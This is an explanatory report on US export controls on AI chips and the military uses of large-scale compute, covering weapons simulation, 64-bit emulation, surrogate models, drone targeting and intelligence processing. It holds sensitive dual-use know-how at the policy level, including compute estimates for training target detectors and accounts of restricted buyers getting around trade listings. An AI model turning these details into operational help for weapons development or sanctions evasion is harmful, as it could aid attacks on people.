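# Military uses of large-scale AI compute and the case for export controls

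## What do AI chip export controls restrict, and what military reason is given for them?

Export controls are government rules on which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave the country and who may receive them. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules for commercial goods that also have military uses. On October 7, 2022, BIS restricted exports to China of the most powerful AI chips, the computers that contain them, and the machines that Chinese factories could use to make such chips. BIS has revised the controls several times since. In November 2026 it extended them to data centres anywhere in the world that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) details this change.

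According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, the United States restricts only a small percentage of its technology exports to China. The AI chips matter because of what they can do together in large numbers.

### Compute, training and inference

Most of the controlled chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs. Engineers first built them to draw images, which, like AI, requires many simple calculations at once. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that AI work consists mainly of multiplying large grids of numbers, which a GPU does far more efficiently than an ordinary processor. The American company Nvidia dominates the market.

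Policy writers often use "compute" loosely to mean chips and the infrastructure around them, as in the American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*. Engineers measure compute in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication.

An AI system uses compute at two stages. A language model consists of a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. In training, a computer runs an enormous body of text through the model in short pieces called tokens, compares each prediction of the next token with the real one, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. In inference the parameters stay fixed, and the finished model does its work: it answers a question, say, or summarises a report. For a standard language model, a rule of thumb gives the cost of training:

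training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 has a simple origin. To process one token, the computer uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust each parameter takes about twice as much arithmetic again, another 4. (Some newer models use only part of their parameters for any given token, and for those one counts the active part.)

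Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, under the rule. Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip, can perform at most about 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At that peak rate, one H200 would need around 200 years, and ten thousand would need a little over a week. A well-run training job might reach about 40 per cent of peak, in which case ten thousand chips would need closer to three weeks.

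Inference involves only the first 2 of the 6 FLOP, so the same model needs about 140 billion FLOP for each token it reads or writes. One chip can do that in a small fraction of a second. The total compute used for inference has no fixed limit because it grows as the owner uses the model.

### How BIS measures a chip

A chip's speed depends on numerical precision, the number of bits used to represent each number. Shorter numbers are less exact, but calculations with them run faster and use less memory. AI works well with short numbers, while much scientific simulation needs 64 bits. Nvidia lists several speeds for the H200, from 67 trillion operations per second at 64 bits to nearly 4,000 trillion at 8 bits. A legal limit in operations per second would mean little unless it also specified the precision.

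BIS deals with this by multiplying speed by bit length. The result is the chip's total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × bit length

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. Manufacturers count it as two operations on their data sheets, which is why the formula contains a 2. In practice, the formula's result is the speed on the data sheet multiplied by the number of bits.

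There is one trap. Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the H200, but that figure assumes "sparse" data, in which at least two of every four values are zero and the chip can skip them. TPP uses the figure for dense data, which is half as large:

TPP of the H200 = 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The 8-bit figure gives the same score, since the chip runs twice as fast on numbers half as long. The 64-bit figure gives a lower score of 67 × 64, or about 4,300. BIS uses the highest score.

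BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced total processing performance (TPP) after companies complained that they could calculate the previous measure in more than one way. It set the main limit at 4,800, with lower limits for data-centre chips that have high performance for their area. The H200's TPP is more than three times the main limit, but would fall just below it if 64-bit speed alone were counted. TPP therefore mostly measures how good a chip is at AI, and the gap between AI performance and 64-bit performance has been growing. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chips doubled about every 1.4 years, while 64-bit speed took between two and four years to double.

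### Licences

A company that wants to send a controlled chip to China has to ask BIS for a licence, which is permission for a particular transaction. Depending on the licensing policy, officials either apply a presumption of denial, refusing unless they find a strong reason to agree, or review the application case by case, judging it on its facts without presuming an answer.

BIS (2022) set a presumption of denial for license applications under the new chip controls. It also claimed authority over chips made outside the United States if they are the direct product of certain American technology or software. Without that provision, the controls would not have covered many of the chips they were meant to restrict, because factories in Taiwan make Nvidia's leading chips.

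In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the policy for the H200 and comparable or weaker chips, moving applications to sell them to buyers in China to case-by-case review, subject to a list of conditions. Most other applications to ship controlled chips to China still face a presumption of denial, according to the law firm Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). BIS expected the change to bring in about 100 more applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when they do not expect a refusal. Since many sellers do not apply under a presumption of denial, a count of refused licences will understate how much trade it prevents.

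### The reason BIS gave in October 2022

BIS gives its military reason for the controls in the preamble of the 2022 rule, the explanatory text before the legal provisions. Most of that reasoning is in two sentences that list what China's armed forces do with advanced chips and supercomputers.

The list begins with the speed and accuracy of "military decision making, planning, and logistics". This covers software that sorts incoming reports, compares possible courses of action or works out how to move fuel and ammunition. BIS then listed autonomous military systems, giving as examples cognitive electronic warfare, radar, signals intelligence and jamming. Signals intelligence means intercepting and analysing an opponent's communications and other emissions. Cognitive electronic warfare uses machine learning to recognise an unfamiliar signal and choose a response to it during the engagement.

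BIS also cited calculations for designing and testing nuclear weapons, hypersonic weapons (which manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound) and other advanced missiles. Designers of these weapons use simulation to study conditions that are expensive, dangerous or politically difficult to create in a test. The last military use BIS cited was the analysis of battlefield effects, which means estimating what a weapon will do to its target and the surroundings. BIS also gave a non-military reason, the use of AI to monitor and track Chinese citizens.

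BIS stated that China was already using chips in these ways. For weapons design, it cited earlier findings by the US government. In 2015 Washington had restricted sales to China's National University of Defense Technology, which had used American processors in two supercomputers, TianHe-1A and TianHe-2. Officials believed these machines contributed to nuclear weapons work. BIS also described computing facilities at restricted organisations where staff designed stealth technology, space planes and hypersonic missiles. It made no comparable case for command software or electronic warfare. Officials may well have had classified evidence for those claims, but readers cannot verify them from the preamble.

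The military argument was never the only one for the semiconductor controls. The Congressional Research Service lists several aims, including keeping the American lead in chips and AI and slowing China's efforts to build a self-sufficient chip industry.

### Three routes from chips to military power

The uses on the BIS list depend on chips in three quite different ways, and evidence about one use is little help in judging the others.

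**Direct calculation.** A weapons laboratory or research institute runs a simulation on the chips to calculate something such as a pressure, a temperature or a flight path. This doesn't require an AI model. Most of what BIS wrote about weapons design and battlefield effects concerns this kind of use. It is also the use that most often needs 64-bit precision, and BIS wrote a separate control for it on supercomputers, which covers parts and equipment as well as chips. The 2022 rule defines a supercomputer as a system that can reach at least 100 petaflops (100 million billion operations per second) at 64 bits, or 200 petaflops at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet. About 1,500 H200s running at their best 64-bit speed would reach the 64-bit threshold.

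**Training a model that a military later adopts.** BIS gave this route much more prominence in its 2023 rule. It wrote that chips below the original limits could still train advanced models, and it listed uses for such models, from automatic target recognition to cyber attacks. The armed forces need not own the chips or even know about the training at the time, because a civilian company can train the model and the finished model is easy to copy. Stored at 16 bits per parameter, the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive and is almost exactly the memory of a single H200. Training the model takes two centuries of chip time, but two or three chips can then run a copy of it.

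**Running models at scale.** A military with a good model may want to run it constantly, on thousands of sensor feeds or intercepted conversations at once. The more it processes, the more compute it needs. A chip shortage would limit how much it could process at one time, but would not stop it from using the model. Faster planning and automated signals intelligence need compute for both training and running models, because a model has to be trained before it can be run.

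A government that wants to block direct calculation has to keep chips away from laboratories. To block the second route, it has to worry about every organisation able to train a strong model, and about models that developers elsewhere publish for anyone to download. The third depends on how many chips the armed forces and their contractors can access, including rented ones.

### Military-civil fusion and the control of a whole country

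All three routes could in principle lead to a narrower rule, under which American companies could sell freely to Chinese buyers other than the People's Liberation Army (PLA, China's armed forces) and its suppliers. Washington took roughly this approach for years, using end-user controls, which depend on who receives an item, and end-use controls, which depend on what the recipient will do with it. Officials widened both as Chinese firms moved closer to the technological frontier. *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China*, from Georgetown University's CSET research centre, describes how the expanded rules came to cover companies such as SMIC, a leading Chinese chip manufacturer.

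Controls of this kind depend on sellers being able to tell military customers from civilian ones. The Chinese government's policy of military-civil fusion draws private companies, universities and civilian technology into military development, and American officials came to see it as a direct threat to that distinction. In 2022, BIS said that its existing limits on Americans' support for foreign weapons programmes generally applied only to people who knew they were contributing to a forbidden use, and that military-civil fusion made this harder to know.

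The same reasoning applies to chips. The same H200 can train a shopping assistant or a target-recognition system. If a university buys one for a civilian laboratory and later takes on a defence contract, an exporter who asked the right questions and received honest answers has broken no rule. If officials can infer little about the eventual use from the buyer's identity, they can still check, before shipment, how powerful the chip is and which country it is going to. BIS based its 2022 chip control on those two facts. It also kept the older tools, and in the same rule it tightened the restrictions on 28 named Chinese organisations.

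A control on a whole country inevitably stops many sales that have no military consequence, and companies objected to this at once. In one of the public comments that BIS answered in 2023, a member of Congress passed on a complaint that the rule was too broad and that foreign and Chinese suppliers would take over the lost business. BIS replied that it meant to keep the controls as focused as possible. The disagreement depends largely on how often civilian chips, or the models trained on them, end up serving the PLA. The policy of military-civil fusion shows that Beijing wants this to happen, which is some reason to expect it, but the policy may fall well short of its aims.

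The US government has since partly returned to judging the customer. Under the January 2026 policy, a company seeking case-by-case review of H200 sales must certify that no end-use or end-user restriction forbids the transaction, and that the Chinese recipient will screen its own customers to keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely.

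## Do AI chips help design nuclear weapons and missiles?

Weapons laboratories ran simulations on the largest computers of their day decades before language models existed. The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, and China followed in 1996. Since then, their laboratories have had to use calculations, old test records and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion to judge whether a warhead still works. Materials inside a warhead change with age, and replacement parts differ slightly from the originals. Engineers use simulation to estimate whether these differences matter.

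Missile designers can still test their designs, so simulation supplements testing. Wind tunnels rarely reproduce the full speed, heat and duration of hypersonic flight at once. Flight tests do, but they are expensive and provide measurements from only a few points on the vehicle. Simulation estimates the airflow and heating between those points and lets designers discard poor shapes before they build anything.

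In both cases the program divides the object and its surroundings into a grid of small cells and stores quantities such as density, temperature and velocity for each cell. It calculates how neighbouring cells affect one another over a tiny step of time, updates every cell, and repeats. Finer grids are more accurate but need much more computation. Halving the width of the cells in three dimensions multiplies their number by eight and usually requires time steps half as long, which makes about sixteen times as much arithmetic, so a laboratory can use almost any increase in computing power.

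### The precision problem

A 64-bit number holds about 16 significant decimal digits, and a 16-bit number about three. The difference matters when a program adds a small change to a large quantity, as a simulation does at every step. In the standard 16-bit format, 2,048 plus 1 gives 2,048, because the format cannot represent 2,049. A program could repeat that addition a million times and still have 2,048. Neural networks tolerate low-precision numbers much better, because training adjusts the parameters until the answers are good despite small errors.

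Nvidia has adapted its data-centre chips to the AI market. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 64-bit speed of its best ones peaked with the H100 in 2022 and then fell. The table compares the H200, which has the same 64-bit speed as the H100, with later chips, in trillions of operations per second on dense data.

| Chip | Native 64-bit | 8-bit | 8-bit speed divided by 64-bit speed |
|---|---|---|---|
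| H200 | 67 | 1,979 | 30 |
| B200 | 40 | 4,500 | 110 |
| B300 | 1.3 | 5,000 | 3,800 |
| Rubin | 33 | 17,500 | 530 |

The H200's 67 teraflops applies only to multiplying matrices (large grids of numbers). Digital Citizen's *AMD MI430X targets 200 TFLOPs of FP64 performance for future supercomputers* lists the H200 at 34 teraflops for other 64-bit arithmetic, level with the Rubin and far ahead of the B300. Yet BIS moved the H200 to case-by-case review in January 2026, while the newer chips, which are no better or much worse at native 64-bit work, still face a presumption of denial.

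A chip's simulation speed depends on how fast it fetches numbers from memory as well as how fast it does arithmetic. Many simulations do little arithmetic on each number they fetch. For example, a program might perform half an operation for every byte. The H200's memory supplies nearly 5 trillion bytes per second, enough for about 2.4 trillion operations per second. The Rubin's memory supplies 22 trillion bytes per second, enough for 11 trillion operations, so it would run this program more than four times as fast as the H200. The B300's memory could support 4 trillion operations per second, but its 64-bit circuits can perform only 1.3 trillion, so it would run the program at about half the H200's speed. A newer AI chip can thus be much better or much worse at simulation than the one before it.

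### Emulating 64-bit arithmetic

Programmers can also build long numbers out of short ones. The leading method is named after Katsuhisa Ozaki, one of its inventors. In its newer version, the software scales a matrix's entries to whole numbers and replaces each one with its remainders after division by a set of small divisors, no two of which share a factor. The chip multiplies the remainders with its fast 8-bit circuits, and the software reconstructs the full answer.

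The product 23 × 31 can be found from remainders after division by 7, 11 and 13. The remainders of 23 are 2, 1 and 10, and those of 31 are 3, 9 and 5. Multiplying each pair and taking remainders again gives 6, 9 and 11. The only whole number below 7 × 11 × 13 = 1,001 with those remainders is 713, the correct product. Matching 64-bit accuracy with 8-bit whole numbers takes 15 or 16 divisors, so one 64-bit matrix multiplication becomes about 16 multiplications in 8-bit. Nvidia offers a form of this method in its standard mathematics library, as *Mixed-Precision Computing for Scientific Discovery* (2026) notes, so any customer can use it.

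How much speed emulation recovers depends on the job. In *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems*, Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues (2026) timed the newer version on three chips. On a B200, emulation with 16 divisors ran 3.5 times as fast as native arithmetic for matrices with 32,768 rows and columns. With 1,024 rows and columns, it ran at less than a third of native speed because preparing and reassembling the numbers took too much of the time. Uchino, Ozaki and Imamura (2026) found the same pattern in *Double-Precision Matrix Multiplication Emulation via Ozaki-II Scheme with FP8 Quantization*. The gain was largest on the GB300, a version of the B300, where emulation raised the speed from 1.1 trillion to 74 trillion operations per second, twice what a B200 achieves natively.

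One drawback is the memory requirement, which rose from 37.5 gigabytes to between 100 and 120 for the largest matrices that Świrydowicz and colleagues tried. Accuracy matched native arithmetic in most of their tests, but it broke down when they rescaled the matrices to mix very large and very small numbers.

The more serious limit is that the method speeds up only the multiplication of large, dense matrices. Of the eleven applications and benchmarks that Świrydowicz and colleagues examined, ten did most of their 64-bit arithmetic in other operations. Those ten include programs for compressible fluid flow, neutron movement and heat conduction, all of which a weapons simulation has to model.

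In *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)*, Matsuoka (2026) disputes how far this limit extends. Matsuoka, who directs RIKEN's Center for Computational Science, a leading Japanese supercomputing centre, argues that programmers can rewrite most of the common building blocks of scientific software as 8-bit matrix operations. In his model, the B300 reaches about 135 trillion operations per second with emulation. He concedes exceptions, including a three-dimensional Fourier transform, which on current chips would take five to seven times as long as the memory alone requires.

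His figures are largely projections, whereas Świrydowicz and colleagues timed working code. But they work for AMD, Nvidia's main rival, which is promoting a chip with 200 trillion native 64-bit operations per second. Much of the disagreement is about how much work it would take to adopt emulation. A weapons laboratory would have to rewrite a large body of old code and then confirm that it could still trust the results. Until someone does that for a full application, it is safer to assume that emulation helps a lot with a minority of simulation work.

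### Surrogate models

AI hardware is more clearly useful for surrogate models, which are neural networks that approximate slow simulations. Scientists run the simulation many times with different inputs, then train the network to predict the output from the input. The trained network makes a prediction in a fraction of a second and runs well at low precision.

Suppose one simulation takes an hour and a designer wants to compare a million variants. Simulating them one after another would take 114 years. If 10,000 simulations were enough to train a surrogate network, running them would take about 14 months, and the network could then estimate the results for all million variants in minutes. The designer would check the most promising few with the original simulation.

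Nearly all the time in this example goes into making the training data, which still requires the slow, precise code. Surrogates therefore let designers learn more from each simulation, but they don't remove the need to run simulations. They are also least reliable on designs unlike any in the training data, which is where designers might most want to use them.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, one of three US weapons laboratories, has worked on this since at least 2019 through a project called Vidya. The laboratory lists more efficient design and decisions about the stockpile among the project's aims, and learning from sparse data among its research problems. Its scientists have more recently added AI agents that set up simulations. Nuclear Engineering International's *AI speeds up fusion target design* describes an agent that turns a plain-language request into a working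 simulation of a fusion fuel capsule, runs it and collects the results. The agent typically ran tens of thousands of simulations at a time and could assemble them into training data for a surrogate model. Fusion capsules are studied for both civilian and military purposes, but the same method would suit any laboratory with a trusted simulation code.

### What American weapons laboratories have bought

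The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) maintains the US nuclear stockpile. In August 2025 it announced that Los Alamos National Laboratory was running OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer with Nvidia GPUs that the laboratory had moved to a classified network (NNSA, 2025). Los Alamos has since ordered a larger machine, Mission, from HPE and Nvidia. NNSA says Mission's purpose is to assess and modernise US nuclear security without nuclear testing.

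Mission's design is better evidence than the announcements, because the laboratory had to match hardware to specific jobs. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Improving Time-To-Insight for National Security Science with ATS-5, Called Mission* (2026), the most complex three-dimensional simulations will run on a partition called Ranger, which has ordinary processors (CPUs) but no GPUs. GPUs handle these simulations badly because the programs fetch scattered data and constantly switch between different calculations. The laboratory will use Rubin GPUs to train AI models with more than 500 billion parameters, run trained models and perform the simpler simulations.

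The laboratory expects Ranger to be more than three times as fast per node as the machine it replaces. It expects the main GPU partition to be 13 times as fast for simulations of a single physical process, and the whole system to cut some work from months to days. These are forecasts, since classified work on Mission will not start until March 2028.

So a laboratory that can buy any chip Nvidia makes has chosen CPUs for its hardest weapons simulations. Export limits based on AI performance do little to restrict CPUs, although BIS's separate control on supercomputers can restrict them. The laboratory is also spending heavily on GPUs, which suggests it expects substantial benefits from AI and from simulations that run well on them.

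The most concrete result so far is Aires Tide, a vehicle that measures the conditions a weapon would meet on the way to its target. Engineers designed it with a commercial AI model and two supercomputers, and they 3D-printed parts of it. NNSA (2026) described it as 15 times cheaper and seven times faster than traditional manufacturing. *US engineers develop Aires Tide flight-test vehicle in five months* (Sampson, 2026) gives the conventional time as about two years, so the speedup is closer to fivefold. Neither figure separates the effect of AI from that of 3D printing. The engineers still needed flight tests, and in May 2026 they dropped the vehicle twice from 32,000 feet over Utah.

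A warhead is much harder to design than an instrument like Aires Tide, but NNSA's administrator, Brandon Williams, expects the same approach to improve warhead designs and speed up production. In *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, Williams (2026) also argues that an outsider could not get a useful weapon design by asking a commercial model for one. The government's programme combines such models with classified data and specialist staff. Williams is promoting his own agency's programme, which is a reason to discount his optimism somewhat. His point about data and staff is more significant, because the need for both limits what the chips can do by themselves.

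### The Chinese record

American officials have accused Chinese supercomputing centres of weapons work for more than a decade. Their main tool is the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which companies may not ship American goods without a licence. In 2015 they used it to restrict the National University of Defense Technology and the centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin that housed its TianHe machines, which they believed were used for nuclear weapons work. The Federal Register (2015) notice gives no evidence for this belief, and the legal standard for a listing is only "reasonable cause to believe".

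The university kept buying goods, under another name and through four addresses that were not on the list, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019). It also developed substitutes. *Why Did China Keep Its Exascale Supercomputers Quiet?* recounts that when trade restrictions kept the university from using Intel accelerators in an upgrade of TianHe-2, it installed Chinese-made ones. The switch took a great deal of software work.

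In April 2021 the US Department of Commerce added Phytium, a Chinese chip designer, to its Entity List, along with two other chip developers and four supercomputing centres. In the department's announcement, *Commerce Adds Seven Chinese Supercomputing Entities to Entity List* (2021), Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo called supercomputing vital to many, and perhaps almost all, modern weapons. Two days before the listing, The Washington Post's *China builds advanced weapons systems using American chip technology* (2021) described a supercomputer in southwest China that simulated heat and drag on hypersonic vehicles. Phytium designed the supercomputer's chips with American software, and a factory in Taiwan made them.

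The machine stood at the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Center. According to an extract from the reporting carried by the University of Colorado Boulder (2021), a PLA major general runs the centre and the trade was legal. The newspaper relied heavily on former officials and analysts, many of them anonymous, but it described a specific machine and task, which the government's notices do not. In March 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Further Restricts China's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025) announced the listing of 27 more Chinese organisations for seeking American goods to support military modernisation. It linked the group to activities including modelling vehicles in hypersonic flight.

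The Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics develops and tests China's nuclear weapons. It has been on the Entity List since 1997, and the Federal Register (2020) records the addition of ten organisations that it owns, operates or works with. In 2023 The Wall Street Journal reported that the academy had bought Intel and Nvidia chips at least a dozen times in two and a half years, mostly from resellers in China. These purchases do not prove that the academy used the chips for weapons simulations, but they show that more than twenty years on the Entity List had not stopped it from buying them.

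China may also need foreign chips less for this kind of work than it once did. A new Chinese supercomputer called LineShine is to reach 2 exaflops (2 billion billion operations per second) with 47,000 CPUs and no foreign chips, according to Wccftech's *AMD MI430X Is The "Highest Performance" FP64 GPU Ever Built*. If that is a 64-bit figure, as is usual for supercomputers, it is twenty times the threshold for a supercomputer in BIS's rule.

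### What more compute adds

A country can build nuclear weapons without AI chips. American scientists designed the first bombs with desk calculators and punched-card machines. China exploded its first nuclear device in 1964 and its first hydrogen bomb in 1967, when the world's fastest computer performed about 3 million operations per second. One H200 is about 20 million times as fast. The early designers could rely on crude calculations because they could check them by exploding a device.

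Even the computers that replaced nuclear testing were small by present standards. According to the National Academies' *Charting a Path in a Shifting Technical and Geopolitical Landscape* (2023), NNSA led the development of machines that performed trillions and then thousands of trillions of operations per second. Los Alamos's Roadrunner was the first to pass a thousand trillion, in 2008. About twenty H200s have the same peak 64-bit speed, though far less memory. To deny a weapons laboratory that much computing power, officials would have to stop shipments small enough to fit in a van. Limits on the total number of chips that China can buy mainly affect the largest simulations and searches through very many designs.

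At that scale, extra compute gives scientists more confidence in their results and speeds up design. Finer grids remove some of the simplifications they once had to accept. Running the same problem thousands of times with slightly different assumptions helps them estimate how far to trust the answer. Surrogate models and AI agents shorten the search for a good design, which helps a government that wants a new weapon quickly.

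It is harder to judge whether an entirely new warhead will work, because scientists check their codes against past tests. The United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests and China 45. Chinese designers therefore have more reason to want computing power, since they must rely more on calculation. But they also have less test data to check those calculations against, and more chips can't replace that data. More compute is therefore likely to help them most with modest changes to designs they have already tested.

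China can fly hypersonic missiles and compare the results with its simulations, so they do not have this problem. Chen reported in *Chinese supercomputer 'too slow' to compete in race for hypersonic weapons* that Ye Youda, a leading researcher on the hypersonic programme, had publicly complained that his project's supercomputer had only a tenth of the speed of its American counterpart. Researchers have an interest in asking for better machines, but the complaint is at least direct testimony that more compute would have helped. China still paraded a hypersonic missile, the DF-17, in 2019. Its engineers could buy foreign-made chips in those years, so the missile does not prove that they could have built it without them. The amounts of compute involved were modest, however. TianHe-2, the fastest computer in the world until 2016, had about the same peak 64-bit speed as 820 H200s.

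## How much compute do military intelligence, command and drones need?

Most of the military uses BIS listed in 2022 involve AI models that find targets, sort intelligence or help commanders plan, and have little to do with weapons simulation. These models work well at low precision, so AI chips suit them, but the amount of computing they need varies enormously. A drone can recognise a tank with a computer the size of a bar of soap, while reading everything a large intelligence service intercepts might take hundreds of data-centre chips.

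### Recognising objects and steering drones

An object detector is a neural network that takes an image and returns labelled boxes around objects such as tanks and trucks. To train one, people draw boxes on example images, and a computer adjusts the network's parameters until its boxes match theirs. On a strike drone, guidance software follows the target's box from frame to frame and steers to keep it in the centre of the view. The operator usually picks the target and the software flies the last stretch, so the drone can still hit it if jamming cuts the radio link.

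In Ukraine, AI guidance raised drones' hit rate from between 10 and 20 per cent to between 70 and 80 per cent, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS that draws on dozens of interviews. Units that once sent eight or nine drones at a target could often send one or two. These figures come from soldiers and manufacturers, not from a controlled trial. Such drones were still rare. Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 of them in 2024, when the country built about 2 million drones of all kinds. Breaking Defense (2025) reported an estimate that the military aimed to have AI guidance on half the drones it bought in 2025.

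Gupta and Reddie (2026) estimate in *The LLM Mirage* that the models have millions of parameters, about a thousandth as many as the smallest language models. They run on Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small computer board for robots. Gupta and Reddie rate the board at roughly a fourteenth of an H200's computing power, which matches the top Jetson Orin version; the cheaper versions are several times slower.

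Parameter counts understate how much compute a detector needs, though, because a detector applies the same small filters at thousands of positions across an image, whereas a language model uses each parameter about once per token. YOLOv8-large, a popular detector, has about 44 million parameters but performs about 165 billion operations on one 640-by-640-pixel image, slightly more than the 70-billion-parameter language model from the earlier example needs for one token. At 30 frames per second, the detector needs about 5 trillion operations per second, around 4 per cent of the peak 8-bit speed of the fastest Jetson Orin. The smallest version of YOLOv8 needs about a twentieth of that.

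The bigger differences are in memory and power use. The detector fits in less than 100 megabytes, while the language model takes up 140 gigabytes. A Jetson Orin draws at most 60 watts. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, far more than a small drone can spare.

Training a detector takes little compute too, as a small Chinese dataset called Zhousidun illustrates. The name means "Zeus's Shield", a Chinese nickname for Aegis, the radar and missile system on American destroyers. It has 608 pictures of warships, mostly American destroyers, with boxes drawn around their radars and missile launchers. Someone, apparently at ShanghaiTech University, posted it on a public website, and researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, found it in August 2023.

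To find out what it was good for, Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Source Assessments of AI Capabilities*, trained YOLOv8-large on 557 of the pictures. They went through the set 200 times on ten Nvidia P100s, a chip from 2016. Since training takes about three times as much arithmetic per image as running the finished network, the cost was roughly:

3 × 165 billion × 557 × 200 ≈ 5.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP

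One H200 could do that much computation in a few minutes, and it is about a hundred-millionth of what was needed to train the 70-billion-parameter model. Developers usually start from a published detector already trained on ordinary photographs. That training takes on the order of 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a day or less on one H200, and anyone can download the result.

The Berkeley team scored its detector by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms. It scored 0.926 on the 51 remaining pictures. The researchers then built a 3D scene of a destroyer at sea and tested the detector on views from the angles a drone or satellite would have. The score fell to 0.45. In these views, 87 per cent of its detections were correct, but it found 26 per cent of the radars and launchers overall and 18 per cent from overhead.

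Gupta and colleagues doubt that any military would field a detector this weak. They also could not establish who made the dataset, which might have come from a naval project or from a student hoping to impress an employer. But they think adding a small number of real drone or satellite images to the dataset could produce a powerful detector. The dataset lacked good pictures of American destroyers, and extra chips would have done little to supply them.

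All of this hardware is below the export limits on AI chips. A P100 has a TPP of about 340, and Gupta and Reddie's ratio implies about 1,100 for the fastest Jetson Orin. BIS's main limit is 4,800, and its lower limits for data-centre chips with high performance for their area start at 1,600. A rule strict enough to cover these boards would also cover the computers in many robots, cameras and cars. Gupta and Reddie use both cases to argue against treating compute as a measure of danger.

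Stricter rules have not kept the boards out of weapons either. Nvidia stopped sales to Russia in 2022, and the United States restricts exports of ordinary electronics there as well as AI chips. Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) nonetheless lists Jetson Orin boards in three kinds of Russian drone and a cruise missile. In one of the drones, the V2U, the board was part of a Chinese mini-computer. A board alone does not show what software it ran, and Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *Nvidia Jetson microcomputer found in russia's new Monochrome missile* (2026) says only that the board in the missile "may indicate" the use of AI.

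On July 6, 2026, Russian operators sent a Molniya drone towards the city of Zaporizhzhia, where it killed three people at a petrol station. According to Ukrainian specialists, the operators chose the area or general target and the drone's software chose the exact object, probably propane tanks. The developers had left the software unencrypted, so the specialists could read it, and they found that it had been trained to recognise petrol station equipment. In early 2025, CSIS had found no real autonomy on the battlefield. Small boards have since gone from following a target to choosing one.

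They are also spreading to other vehicles. Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (December 2026) reported that a Ukrainian brigade had tested AI navigation on a ground robot in combat.

Larger models could still help, mostly before the drone takes off. Ukraine's defence ministry depended on volunteers and private companies to label many of its training pictures. A large model could label most of them and leave people to check the results, or supply answers for a small model to imitate. It is less clear that a large model would be better at the detection itself. The ministry's team found several small models, each trained for a particular kind of drone footage, much more accurate than a single comprehensive one. Gupta and colleagues note that vision transformers, a newer kind of network that needs more compute, beat detectors like YOLO by at least 17 per cent on almost all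 the popular tests. But vision transformers are harder to train and poorly suited to the small computers on drones.

Training drones in simulation also takes compute. In reinforcement learning, software flies a simulated aircraft over and over, and the training rewards whatever works. For one aircraft, this can take little compute. A racing drone built at the University of Zurich beat human champions in 2022 after less than an hour of simulated training on a desktop workstation.

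Coordinating a group of drones is much harder than controlling one, because each drone's best move depends on what the others do. The nearest civilian comparison may be OpenAI Five, a team of five software agents that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019. Training it took about 7 × 10²² FLOP, not counting the work of the CPUs that ran the game. A hundred H200s could do that much training in about three weeks. Drone swarms in Ukraine were still small experiments in early 2025, so nobody knows how much compute a useful swarm would need. If limits on data-centre chips hold back drones at all, they are most likely to affect swarms.

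### Sorting and searching intelligence

Intelligence services collect far more data than people can review. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an executive at the American satellite company Maxar estimated in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's images. Ukraine's Delta system, which combines reports from drones, satellites, microphones and intercepted messages on a shared map, takes in tens of terabytes of data a day.

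Software processes the data in stages. Models first turn raw material into short records, such as the type of a vehicle and where and when it was seen. Other software then matches records that seem to describe the same object, a step called fusion, and analysts search the results. It is often better to run the first stage close to the sensor. Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that listens for drones and missiles, has a shoebox-sized computer at each station. A station costs about $500, and its detections usually appear in Delta within 12 seconds. When a new weapon appears, the team needs about a week to collect enough recordings to train the model on its sound.

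Ordinary object detectors can process a lot of imagery with few chips. A day of satellite images covering 3 million square kilometres, at 30 centimetres per pixel, would make about 80 million squares of 640 by 640 pixels. One H200 at 40 per cent of its peak speed could run YOLOv8-large on all of them in about nine hours, though analysts would still have to check the detections.

Using a language model for the reading takes much more compute, because the model needs about as much arithmetic for one token as the detector needs for a whole image. The table gives rough estimates for three jobs, again assuming that chips run at 40 per cent of peak performance.

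| Job | Model | H200s needed |
|---|---|---|
| Search 1,000 live video feeds, 30 frames per second | YOLOv8-large | 13 |
| Describe one frame per second from the same feeds | 70-billion-parameter model that accepts images, 1,000 tokens per frame | 350 |
| Read the transcripts of 1 million hours of speech per day | 70-billion-parameter model, 12,000 tokens per hour | 50 |

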